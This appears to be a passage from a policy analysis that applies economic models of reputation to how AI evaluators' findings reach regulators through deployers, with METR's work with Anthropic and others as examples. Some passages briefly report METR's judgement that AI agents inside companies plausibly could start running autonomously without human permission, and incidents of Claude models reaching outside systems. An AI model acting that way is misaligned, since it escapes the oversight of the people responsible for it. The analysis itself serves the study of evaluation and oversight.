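A biased evaluator reports bad results less often through a deployer than directly to the regulator, unless it would have hidden them all either way. Li proved this in general. The weight on reputation, α, at which the evaluator starts to report honestly also rises, from about 0.61 to about 0.72 in the worked case. At α = 0.65, a biased evaluator reports a bad result directly about one time in 25, but never reports one to a deployer with the same weight on reputation.

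The deployer's effect on the evaluator's honesty depends heavily on the accuracy of the test. When the test is right six times in ten, the deployer has almost no effect, because even after learning the truth about the model, the regulator can infer little about whether anyone lied. When the test is perfect, adding a deployer reduces the evaluator's honesty by more than two thirds. A clean report on an unsafe model then proves that someone lied. If the evaluator reported directly, it must have been the evaluator, whose reputation falls to zero. If the report came through a deployer, either of them could have lied, and the evaluator's reputation falls only to 0.32.

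Better tests still help the regulator when a deployer passes on the report, but much less than when the evaluator reports directly. With a perfect test and a deployer in the middle, her squared error is about 0.21. That is worse than the 0.17 she gets when an evaluator reports directly using a test that is right nine times in ten. On these figures, she would gain more from hearing the evaluator directly than from eliminating every error in the test.

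### One party's honesty supports the other's

A more honest deployer also makes the evaluator more honest, because the regulator has less reason to suspect the deployer when something goes wrong and puts more of the blame on the evaluator. Clean reports become more persuasive too, which gives the evaluator more reason to lie, but that effect is weaker. The two parties' honesty levels are therefore strategic complements. Li found that when both care enough about reputation, an increase in either one's concern makes both more honest.

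This could help a regulator who has power over only the deployer or only the evaluator. She may be able to penalise a company that sells AI services in her country but not a small research group abroad that tests its models. In the worked case, suppose the deployer's weight on reputation rises from 1 to 5 and the evaluator's stays at 1. A biased deployer then passes on 79 per cent of bad findings instead of 19. The share that a biased evaluator reports also rises, from 19 to 27 per cent. The probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator rises from 0.35 to 0.57.

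The deployer has limited influence on the evaluator, however. If the deployer doesn't care about its reputation, a biased evaluator reports 17 per cent of bad findings. If the deployer is perfectly honest, the evaluator reports 32 per cent, the same as when it reports directly. Disciplining the deployer helps mostly by improving the deployer's own behaviour.

Complementarity also means that weakening one party's incentives harms the whole chain. Li points out that a source's effective concern for reputation falls when the decision maker can't identify it, because she can't put much blame on any one of several possible sources. AI companies sometimes publish results from outside testers without naming them. Suppose a regulator knows that two red teams worked on a model but not which one tested the filter. As a rough approximation, each team's weight on reputation falls by half, which in the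 worked case takes it from 1 to 0.5, below the threshold for any honesty. Biased evaluators then hide every bad finding, and the probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator falls from 0.35 to 0.29. Naming the evaluator for each test would be an easy way to avoid this.

### Do people share out blame in this way?

In Li's model, blame is shared because the regulator reasons correctly about probabilities. Real regulators may divide blame differently. Economists have run experiments on how people treat someone who acts through an intermediary, mostly using variants of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and others may pay to punish an unfair split.

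Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that third parties punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer player when the transaction involved an intermediary, even a completely passive one. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, found a similar effect when players delegated the decision to someone who could choose only between two unfair divisions. Players who got their selfish outcome this way were punished less and kept more money than those who chose it themselves. An observer has no good reason to excuse someone for acting through a passive or powerless intermediary, so participants in these experiments reduced blame more than Li's rational regulator would.

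*Shifting Blame?* suggests the opposite, and its experiment is closer to a reporting chain because the intermediary delivers a message. It compared unfair decisions announced by the decision maker with those announced by a spokesperson. When shifting blame was possible, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news. People seem to resent someone who appears to hide behind another person. If a regulator reacted this way, blame sharing would weaken or even reverse, since each party would lose more reputation because of the other's involvement.

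None of these experiments reproduces the central uncertainty in Li's model, where the regulator does not know whether there was a finding to suppress or, if there was, who suppressed it. They measure anger about unfairness, whereas reputation in the model is an estimate of someone's motives. Still, they suggest that the size of the effect depends on how the regulator views the arrangement. She may well be more forgiving of an evaluator whose contract required it to report through the deployer than of one that chose to.

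### When the evaluator can choose its route

Li also considered a sender who can choose between reporting directly and using an intermediary. The evaluator chooses before it runs the test, and the regulator sees which route it took. Objective evaluators report directly with some fixed probability, perhaps out of habit or because of limited resources. If biased evaluators report directly more or less often than that, the regulator can infer something about an evaluator's motives from its route.

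Li's Proposition 3 covers the case in which a biased deployer cares so little about its reputation that it hides every bad finding. What a biased evaluator does then depends on how much it cares about its own. With θ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the ranges are roughly as follows:

- Below α = 0.55, it reports directly more often than an objective evaluator does. It is going to claim that the model is safe in any case, and wants the regulator to believe it.
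- Between 0.55 and 0.72, it uses the deployer more often than an objective evaluator does. Protection from blame is now worth more to it than the lost credibility.
- Above 0.72, it chooses each route as often as an objective evaluator does, and the choice reveals nothing.

The proof in Li's *Web Appendix A Additional Proofs* explains the last range. An evaluator that cares this much about reputation reports some bad results on either route, and its expected payoff before the test is the same on both. If biased evaluators favoured one route, the regulator would think worse of every evaluator that used it, and the biased ones would switch to the other.

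Near the top of the middle range, a biased evaluator is also more likely to use a deployer that the regulator already distrusts. A deployer with an excellent reputation takes little of the blame when things go wrong. Li also concludes that an intermediary may benefit from appearing biased, because biased senders will bring it more information.

These results fit commissioned AI testing poorly, because the contract usually determines whether the evaluator reports to the regulator directly or through the deployer. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They class the tester's work product as confidential and forbid the tester to disclose it. The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on it. One excerpt permits disclosures that law or a court order requires, but the tester must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part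 in the proceedings. An evaluator under these terms can't simply decide to take a bad finding to a regulator. Reporting through the company is therefore no sign of bias, since an objective evaluator under the same contract would do the same.

The terms between evaluators and deployers vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on the industry. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. In the pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information. Until a company approved the inclusion of such information, it could also leave the pilot without any announcement. METR could therefore report directly to the public, but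 on terms it had negotiated with the companies it was assessing. A regulator could learn from those terms how much bargaining power each side had, but not much about whether METR was objective.

An evaluator can test models that are already on sale and publish what it finds, or it can sign an agreement and see models before release. The agreement gives it better information, so even objective evaluators have a reason to sign, and the regulator shouldn't infer much about an evaluator's bias from its choice. Li's result might suggest that biased evaluators with moderate concern for reputation would prefer the agreement, but in Li's model the sender has the same information whichever route it takes.

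### Assumptions to check against the evidence

If the contract fixes the route, the basic two-link model is the relevant one. How well it describes AI evaluation depends on several assumptions:

- Both biased parties want approval. An evaluator might instead want strict measures against every model.
- Reputation means reputation with the regulator. An evaluator may care more about what the deployer thinks of it.
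- The parties' types are independent. If deployers choose their evaluators, a biased deployer may look for a biased evaluator, and objective parties may also find each other.
- Messages are cheap talk. In practice an evaluator can supply transcripts and logs, and the deployer must then decide which of them to leave out.
- The regulator hears only from the deployer. A legal duty to report, or a whistleblower, could give her another source.
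- She eventually learns whether the model was safe. Without that, she has no later evidence with which to judge either party.
- Objective parties are always honest. Li shows that if they also care strongly enough about their reputations, the collapse that Morris described can occur at either link, and the regulator then learns nothing.

The assumption that the deployer has no information of its own is false in many cases. OpenAI, for example, describes its outside testing as an addition to extensive internal testing across capability and risk areas. Li's conclusions still hold if the deployer's own information is weak enough, but they can change completely if that information is better than the evaluator's.

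Li (2007), in *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries*, studied communication through an intermediary, using the example of drug companies that try to influence doctors. An objective intermediary reports its own, better information and disregards the sender's, while a biased one uses the sender's message selectively. Suppose a deployer's internal test came out bad and the evaluator's came out clean. A biased deployer can report that the model is safe, with some chance of being right. If evaluators are honest, their clean reports are more reliable, so the deployer risks less by setting its own result aside. More honest evaluators can therefore make the deployer less honest. In the published version, *Well‐Informed Intermediaries in Strategic Communication*, Li (2012) concluded that measures to make the sender more honest always worsen the intermediary's distortion and may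 leave the decision maker worse off overall.

This would reverse the policy lesson of the basic model. A regulator who penalised dishonest evaluators could get worse information, and would do better to focus on the deployer. But the result depends on an objective deployer discarding the evaluator's finding and reporting only its own. An honest AI company would more naturally report both, particularly if the evaluator had tried something the company had not.

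Which version fits probably depends on the test. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had outside assessors review its experiments instead of repeating them, because few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure to run them. In that case, the deployer clearly knew more than the assessors. In the invented office assistant example, the company learned of the split-request attack from the red team. If its own staff had never tried the attack, the company had no better information to report, and the basic model fits better.

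## Longer chains and links with different aims

In the earlier example of a bank that buys its AI model from a developer, a finding passes through three links: the red team, the developer and the bank. Li extended the model to any number of links. Each link has the same θ and α, wants approval if it is biased, and hears only from the link before it. Only the evaluator has any information about the AI model.

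### Each extra link makes the others less honest

If there are k links and each passes on a bad finding with probability n, the finding reaches the regulator with probability N = nᵏ. The formulas for the gain and loss from hiding a bad finding are otherwise the same as for two links.

In Proposition 6, Li states that all biased links are equally honest, wherever they are in the chain, and become less honest as the chain gets longer. The table continues the worked case (θ = 0.5, p = 0.9, α = 1). Its last column compares the fall in the regulator's average squared error with what it would be if everyone were honest.

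| Number of links | Share of bad findings a biased link passes on | Probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator | Share of the test's benefit she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.1% |

Adding a third link stops about half of the bad findings that would reach the regulator through two. If the red team, the developer and the bank were each as honest as an evaluator reporting alone, 29 per cent of bad findings would reach the regulator, but shared blame lowers this to 19 per cent.

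As with two links, a link's position doesn't matter, because each link need only consider the cases in which the finding would otherwise reach the regulator.

A regulator can therefore put pressure on whichever link she can reach. Suppose the bank's weight on reputation rises from 1 to 5 and the others stay at 1. The probability that a bad finding arrives rises from 0.19 to 0.30, and it would rise by the same amount if the red team's or the developer's weight had changed instead. Removing one link would help more, raising the probability to 0.35.

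In practice, a link's position in the chain probably does matter. Li's regulator never learns what the links told each other, but a real bank regulator could ask the bank for the report it received from the developer. A bank that had passed the report on faithfully would gladly produce it. The regulator could then work backwards to the link that changed the message. The bank would face questions first and would have the least chance of shifting blame to the others.

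### Honesty in a very long chain

Li adds that biased links stop telling the truth altogether once the chain is long enough. The equations support this only if concern for reputation is fairly weak. Otherwise, honesty still falls with every added link but can level off above zero.

In a very long chain, bad findings almost never arrive, so a clean report tells the regulator almost nothing. She leaves the probability of safety at 0.5 and each link's reputation at θ. A bad finding that does arrive still lowers the probability of safety to 1 − p and raises each link's reputation to θ/n. By hiding one, a biased link gains (2p − 1)/2 in permissiveness and gives up α(θ/n − θ) in reputation. The credit for delivering a bad finding is greatest when every biased link hides everything. In that case n = θ, so a finding that arrives proves that every link is objective, and the credit is worth α(1 − θ).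 Complete dishonesty can therefore last in arbitrarily long chains only if this credit is too small, which means

α < (2p − 1)/(2(1 − θ)).

In the worked case, the threshold for α is 0.8. With α = 0.75, a biased link passes on some bad findings in a chain of two but none in a chain of three or more. With α = 1, a biased link passes on some bad findings however long the chain is. The overall pass-on rate settles at 2αθ/(2αθ + 2p − 1), or about 0.56, which means a biased link passes on about 11 per cent of the bad findings it receives. The probability that a bad finding gets through the whole chain still tends to zero as the chain grows, because some are lost at every link.

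For chains of realistic length, the distinction makes little difference to how much the regulator hears. But it does show how reputation still matters when blame is spread so thinly that nobody fears being caught. A biased link's only remaining reason to be honest is then the credit it gets when bad news arrives.

### A red team that wants strict measures

So far, every biased link has wanted the model approved. Now suppose the red team belongs to a group that campaigns for strict rules. If the red team is biased, it wants the model restricted whatever the test shows. It passes on every bad result and sometimes reports a clean result as bad, perhaps by presenting a trivial weakness as serious. The developer still wants approval and may hide what the red team reports.

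Li's Proposition 4 covers opposed biases like these, using the example of a pro-war government and an anti-war newspaper. The two parties' honesty levels are then strategic substitutes, so when one becomes more honest, the other becomes less so.

The developer again reduces both the red team's influence and the blame the red team faces, but this time it reduces influence more. In the worked example, an alarmist red team that reported directly would gain 0.60 by inventing a bad finding and lose 0.60 in reputation. If its reports instead go through a developer who stops 24 per cent of bad ones, then before the red team adjusts, the gain falls to 0.40 but the reputational loss falls only to 0.50, so the red team has reason to be more honest.

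The reason is again what the regulator knows at each point. The developer's dishonesty matters only when the red team reported a bad result and the regulator heard a clean one. In equilibrium, she puts the probability of this at 29 per cent when a clean report arrives, but at only 11 per cent once the model has proved safe, which is what a red team with a clean result expects. She therefore allows more for the developer's interference when she acts than when she judges the red team.

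With the usual values for both parties, a biased red team reports 45 per cent of its clean results truthfully, compared with 32 per cent if it reported directly. A biased developer passes on 53 per cent of the bad reports it receives, compared with 19 per cent when the red team shares its bias. The developer is more exposed to suspicion here because nobody suspects this red team of hiding a bad result.

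A genuine bad result now reaches the regulator with probability 0.76, but about 22 per cent of the bad reports she receives come from clean tests. Her squared error is 0.20, lower than the 0.22 when both parties may favour approval. Li warns that opposed biases do not always help her, because both clean and bad results can be distorted.

If the regulator made the developer perfectly honest, the red team's honesty would fall back from 45 to 32 per cent and she would receive more false alarms. Her squared error would still fall from 0.20 to 0.17, so substitution weakens the case for disciplining the developer in this example but does not overturn it.

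A developer is unlikely to hire a red team that it expects to exaggerate. It is more likely to deal with one when an independent group tests a model already on sale and sends the company its findings.

### A link that makes mistakes

A link can also lose information by mistake. For example, an employee at the bank who copies test results into a form might sometimes tick the wrong box. In Li's Proposition 5, the intermediary is honest but occasionally sends the opposite of what it received. Lost credibility and shared blame again have opposite effects on how much a biased evaluator lies. Li found that rare mistakes by the intermediary make the evaluator lie more if its pass-on rate is above 2 − √2 (about 0.59) and less if the rate is below that.

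These effects are small in the cases worked out here. Suppose the employee reverses one report in 20:

- In the worked case, a biased evaluator still reports about 32 per cent of its bad results.
- With α = 5, the share falls from 91 to 89 per cent.
- With a prior reputation of 0.1 and α = 1, it rises from 13 to 15 per cent.

Most of the harm comes from the mistakes themselves.

In practice, though, an overworked compliance officer is usually much more likely to mislay a bad finding than to invent one. The regulator then has the same two explanations for a missing finding as when the intermediary is biased towards approval. Blame sharing is again the stronger effect, so poor record-keeping gives dishonest evaluators some cover even when the developer has nothing to hide. If an otherwise honest developer mislays one bad finding in ten, a biased evaluator reports 27 per cent of its bad results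 instead of 32 per cent. The probability that a finding reaches the regulator falls from 0.66 to 0.57, slightly more than the lost paperwork alone would explain.

### A deployer with its own test results

Suppose a company has spent months testing how well its model can break into computer networks, with full access to the model, while an outside team has had two weeks and limited access. The company's result is right 95 per cent of the time and the outside team's 70 per cent. An example in Li's companion paper on well-informed intermediaries uses these accuracies, and in it a biased company is more willing to hide its own bad result if the outside team reported a clean one.

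Suppose a company puts a weight of 2 on reputation and everyone has a prior reputation of 0.5. If biased outside teams hide all their bad results, their clean reports are weak evidence. A biased company that has a bad result of its own and a clean report from outside then tells the truth 62 per cent of the time. If outside teams become completely honest, their clean reports are stronger evidence, and the company tells the truth in that situation only 15 per cent of the time. But it also receives fewer clean reports. These two changes nearly cancel, so the regulator's squared error falls only from 0.091 to 0.090.

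With a weight on reputation of 0.8, the company admits to a bad result only when the outside team also found one, and even then only sometimes. When outside teams report twice as many of their bad results, a biased company's admissions in such cases fall from 46 to 23 per cent, so the regulator learns exactly as much as before.

In these two examples, more honest senders mostly leave the decision maker no better off, which is milder than Li's warning that they can leave her worse off.

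Li found that if both parties instead report to the regulator separately, more honesty from one encourages more from the other, because a lie is less persuasive when the other party is likely to contradict it. But if both are so biased that they always lie, two false all-clears can mislead the regulator more than one.

### Chains without reputation

In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to chains in which nobody cares about reputation and each party wants a somewhat different decision. They first considered pure strategies, in which a party always sends the same message in the same circumstances. The order of the intermediaries then doesn't matter, as in Li's model, and adding an intermediary can't improve communication.

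The earlier example of cheap talk without reputation shows why. The evaluator wanted restrictions 0.1 lighter than the regulator did, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the regulator set them at 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". Suppose the report now goes through a deployer who wants restrictions 0.2 lighter than the regulator does. On hearing "high", the deployer would ideally like 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it passes the message on. A deployer who wants them 0.3 lighter would ideally like 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it changes "high" to "low" whenever it can. The regulator expects this, so she learns nothing from the message.

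In these equilibria, a mildly biased intermediary does no harm, but one link with a strong enough bias can ruin communication along the chain. In Li's model, every link that might be biased loses some findings. The results differ because Ambrus and colleagues assume that everyone knows exactly how biased each party is. A regulator dealing with an AI company is probably closer to the situation in Li's model, since she doesn't know whether the company hides bad results.

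The results change when an intermediary mixes, sending different messages on different occasions after hearing the same thing. Suppose the evaluator wants restrictions 0.3 heavier than the regulator does. If it reported directly, the regulator would learn nothing. Now let it report through a deployer who wants them 0.1 lighter. The formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) give the following equilibrium:

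1. The evaluator reports "low" if danger is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise.
2. The deployer always passes on "low". It passes on "high" with probability 0.625 and changes it to "low" the rest of the time.
3. The regulator sets restrictions at 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high".

After a "high" report, average danger is 0.6 and the deployer would like restrictions of 0.5. Restrictions of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from that, so the deployer is willing to randomize between them. An evaluator that has measured a danger of exactly 0.2 would also like restrictions of 0.5, so it is indifferent too. Below 0.2 it prefers to report "low". The deployer's interference makes the evaluator's message believable and reduces the regulator's squared error from 0.083 to 0.073. The gain is small, but the evaluator could not have conveyed any information by reporting to her directly.

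A company would not choose at random which warnings to soften, but Ambrus and colleagues show that slight uncertainty about the intermediary's bias has almost the same effect. Companies with a slightly stronger bias soften the report, those with a slightly weaker one pass it on, and the regulator can't tell which kind she faces.

Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved the stronger result that however far apart the interests of the expert and the decision maker are, some self-interested mediator serves the decision maker as well as the best neutral one could. According to Li's description of this work, a mediator biased in the opposite direction to the expert can improve communication by countering the bias in the expert's messages. Ivanov (2014) later gave a simple condition for a mediator to help, which also covers cases where direct cheap talk would convey nothing.

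A mediator improves reports only if its bias is the right size and in the right direction, so it would be risky to conclude that AI companies improve the reports that pass through them. In the example above, the equilibrium exists only if the deployer wants restrictions between about 0.07 and 0.20 lighter than the regulator does. Ivanov shows that a suitable mediator exists, but not that the regulator will have one. In *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013), the legislature appoints the committee that deals with a lobbyist, and it can do best by choosing a biased one. A regulator can't choose the deployer, because the deployer is whichever company built or bought the model.

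### If the regulator could design the chain

Ambrus and colleagues also give an example in which the arrangement of the intermediaries matters more than their biases. In the mirror image of that example, the evaluator again wants restrictions 0.1 lighter than the regulator does, and two intermediaries want them 0.8 lighter. Neither would pass on "high" if it were the only intermediary. But suppose the evaluator tells each of them separately, and each reports to the regulator. If their reports conflict, she assumes the worst and imposes the heaviest restrictions. Neither intermediary wants that, so each repeats what it heard as long as it expects the other to do so.

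In AI reporting, the red team could send its finding to the developer and the bank at the same time, and each could report to the regulator. This would fail if the developer and the bank agreed on a common story. The regulator would also have to be willing to restrict a model heavily because the two companies disagree, even though the disagreement might be an honest mistake. Still, a second company can help the regulator if it reports in parallel with the first, though it would do harm as another link in the chain.

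Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, asks how a manager should arrange experts who each have private information. His simplest example has two experts, who could be outside evaluators of an AI model. The AI model's safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each evaluator's test comes out clean with a probability equal to that safety. The regulator wants permissiveness to match safety, and both evaluators want it higher by the same known amount, b. Nobody cares about reputation. Migrow first looks at pure strategies.

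If both evaluators report directly to the regulator, both tell the truth only if b is at most 1/8. If the regulator relies on only one of them, that evaluator tells the truth when b is at most 1/6. One evaluator can also report to the other, who then tells the regulator either that both tests were bad or that at least one was clean. The regulator sets permissiveness at 1/4 after the first message and 5/8 after the second. If both tests were bad, lying would raise permissiveness by 3/8, which is more than the evaluators want unless b is more than 3/16. The evaluators stay honest at higher values of b with this vaguer message because the only available lie changes permissiveness so much.

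The line is therefore better for the regulator than direct reports when b is above 1/8 and at most 3/16. At b = 0.15, for example, her squared error is about 0.052 with the line and 0.056 if she hears one honest evaluator directly. When b is below 1/8, she does better to hear both separately, which reduces her squared error to 0.042.

Migrow found more generally that the manager should group experts with similar biases and let one member of each group summarise its information. A lead evaluator could summarise the results of several testing firms in this way. The benefit comes from combining different test results, so it is not a reason to add a company that only forwards another firm's results. The manager in Migrow's model decides who reports to whom, a power that regulators usually lack in commissioned AI testing.

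## Whose opinion the evaluator depends on

In every version of Li's model so far, an evaluator that cares about its reputation cares what the regulator thinks of it. A contracted evaluator also has to care what the deployer thinks, because the deployer decides whether it sees the next model before release, how much time it gets with the model, how fully staff answer its questions and, if it charges for its work, whether it earns anything. Brundage and colleagues note that future access depends on a cooperative relationship, so evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put that relationship at risk. Auditors in other fields feel similar pressure, but mandatory audits, standard contract terms and public oversight partly protect them.

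### A payoff with two reputations

The client's opinion can go straight into the evaluator's payoff, which becomes

permissiveness + α × reputation with the regulator + V × chance that the deployer renews.

V is the value of continuing to work with the deployer. If reporting a bad finding lowers the chance of renewal by d, the evaluator loses β = V × d in goodwill. For example, if V is 2 and a bad report cuts the chance of renewal from 90 to 80 per cent, β is 0.2, which is worth as much to the evaluator as 20 points of permissiveness.

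Suppose the evaluator reports directly to the regulator and the deployer reads the same report. A biased evaluator now gains (2p − 1)/(2 − n) + β by hiding a bad finding, and the formula for its expected loss of reputation with the regulator is unchanged. An evaluator that doesn't mind whether the regulator approves the model but still needs the client gains only β by hiding the finding.

The table uses the earlier worked case (θ = 0.5, p = 0.9, α = 1). Half of all evaluators are objective and report everything. The columns show how the other half behaves, depending on whether it wants approval or only the client's goodwill.

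| Goodwill lost by reporting a bad finding (β) | Share of bad findings reported if the evaluator wants approval | Share reported if it only needs the client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The client's opinion completely outweighs the regulator's once β passes about 0.34 for an evaluator that wants approval, and about 0.87 for one that only needs to please the client. Below those values, the evaluator reports some of its bad findings. At β = 0.6, an evaluator with no opinion about the model is as dishonest as a biased one with no client to please. Checking evaluators only for bias towards approval would therefore miss part of the problem.

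### When the client also carries the report

The client has more influence over the evaluator if the report reaches the regulator through the deployer. In Li's model, the evaluator can ignore the cases in which the deployer hides the finding. It can't ignore them when goodwill is at stake, because the deployer reads the finding even if it hides it from the regulator. The evaluator therefore loses β in goodwill every time it reports a finding, but earns credit with the regulator only if the deployer passes the finding on.

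If the deployer's pass-on rate is m, an evaluator that only needs the client is willing to report a bad finding when

m × (reputation it would lose with the regulator by a clean report) × α ≥ β.

Suppose the deployer passes on 59 per cent of bad findings, as in the two-link worked case, and β is 0.1. The evaluator then reports 67 per cent of its bad findings, compared with 95 per cent if it reported directly to the regulator. It hides all of them once β passes 0.39, compared with 0.87 under direct reporting. The regulator's good opinion is worth less to the evaluator partly because the evaluator may report a finding and still not earn it, and partly because the deployer would share the blame for a missing finding.

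This assumes that the deployer dislikes hearing bad news. Many companies want to hear it in private so they can fix the problem, and object only when it reaches outsiders. An evaluator for such a company has good reason to be frank in its private report and cautious in its public one. A regulator who relies on the public version would be less well informed than the company's own managers.

An evaluator can also earn a company's goodwill by being honest. A clean report helps a company more if it comes from an evaluator known to criticise its clients, so a company that wants outsiders to trust its reports may choose to keep a critical evaluator. In that case d is small and could even be negative.

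### What METR's working relationships changed

The evaluator METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the design of its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and its judgement calls along the way. This reliance was one reason METR let companies leave the pilot without an announcement. METR also set what it called a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

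METR sometimes left out claims unflattering to a company, saying they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Those cuts may well have been reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether METR was as ready to drop equally weak or marginal claims that flattered the company.

The option to leave silently probably matters more. A company that disliked its private report could withdraw without the public knowing. Four companies appear in the published report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. METR reduced the harm a bad finding could do to the companies so that they would participate at all.

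Its main conclusion was still uncomfortable for them. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made such an operation very robust. An evaluator loses less goodwill by judging the whole industry than by judging one client, since no company has to answer for the verdict alone. An industry-wide verdict is also less useful to a regulator deciding which company to visit first.

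METR stood by its claims and conclusions and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

### Public disagreement with a client

Evidence on the other side came in May 2026, when METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was used, but METR thought this provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had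 counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR reviewed Anthropic's report as first received, then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. It published both reviews and advised readers to use the first. Otherwise Anthropic could have corrected the errors and left readers with a review of the corrected version, as if the errors had never existed.

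METR had already criticised the company that March. In its review of Anthropic's report on the same model's sabotage risk, METR said several of the supporting claims were weak unless backed by further analysis and experiments. It also identified minor cases of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. In November, as described earlier, it publicly disputed whether Anthropic's July models had stayed below an early-warning threshold.

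An evaluator that put its client's goodwill first would probably not have published these criticisms. They are weaker evidence that METR would publish a finding that could stop a release. In all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, so a regulator who read them had no strong reason to restrict the model. In May and March, METR based part of its confidence on what had happened since the model's release. A company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a recommendation to withdraw a product, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have not yet included such a recommendation.

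METR kept its access after the criticism. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate incidents in which Claude models had reached real outside systems, with access to transcripts and employees. In October, Anthropic announced the embedded team. This does not show that d is close to zero, because Anthropic was by then under heavy public pressure to admit outsiders, and dropping its best-known critic would have looked bad. The investigation agreement also ran for only eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agreed, and an evaluator on terms that short comes up for renewal very often.

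Control over the text has varied just as much. METR (2026) disclosed that it had assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit its draft summary before METR signed off the final text. The assessment rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. The veto may have gone unused because Anthropic was tolerant, or because the reviewers knew roughly what it would accept.

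The embedded team has better terms. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But these terms don't oblige Anthropic to invite METR back after a report it dislikes.

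### Money, tokens and friends

METR's funding rules address the most obvious conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports. It does use the companies' models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering, and describes the amount of free use as significant.

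METR can afford to turn down company money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about 17 million dollars received through that project, a collaborative funding initiative. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026. Public bodies also support METR, with the UK's AI Security Institute funding it and the European AI Office paying it for technical assistance. Regulators' opinion of METR therefore affects its income as well as its influence, which should raise α.

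Critics think that these rules miss the main conflicts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, too few to keep track of a company with thousands. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

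Gyges also reports that METR received ten million dollars from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, financed that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving's money was always likely to end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

Similar complaints reached the White House. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that some officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One lead outside investigator of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has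 always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

That reply explains why the ties exist, but ties that are hard to avoid can still influence a report. An evaluator may soften a sentence because a friend will have to answer for it, even if no contract depends on the wording. In the model this is another source of β, and a rule about donations doesn't reduce it.

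Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has proposed a different safeguard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones. If this works, hiding a bad finding becomes riskier, which makes the evaluator's wider reputation matter more relative to the client's goodwill. But it works only for evidence that the company allows to be published, and in November Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

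The tokens are probably the weaker part of Gyges's case. With 71 million dollars in new commitments, METR could buy a good deal of computing for itself. But only the developer can provide the internal logs of an unreleased model or an hour with the engineer who trained it. METR therefore depends on developers much more for access than for money, and donors can't remove that dependence. One alternative Curi mentions is to replace METR with large contractors that already evaluate AI for clients. This might reduce the social ties, but evaluators would again be paid by the clients they evaluate, a problem that credit rating agencies have had for half a century.

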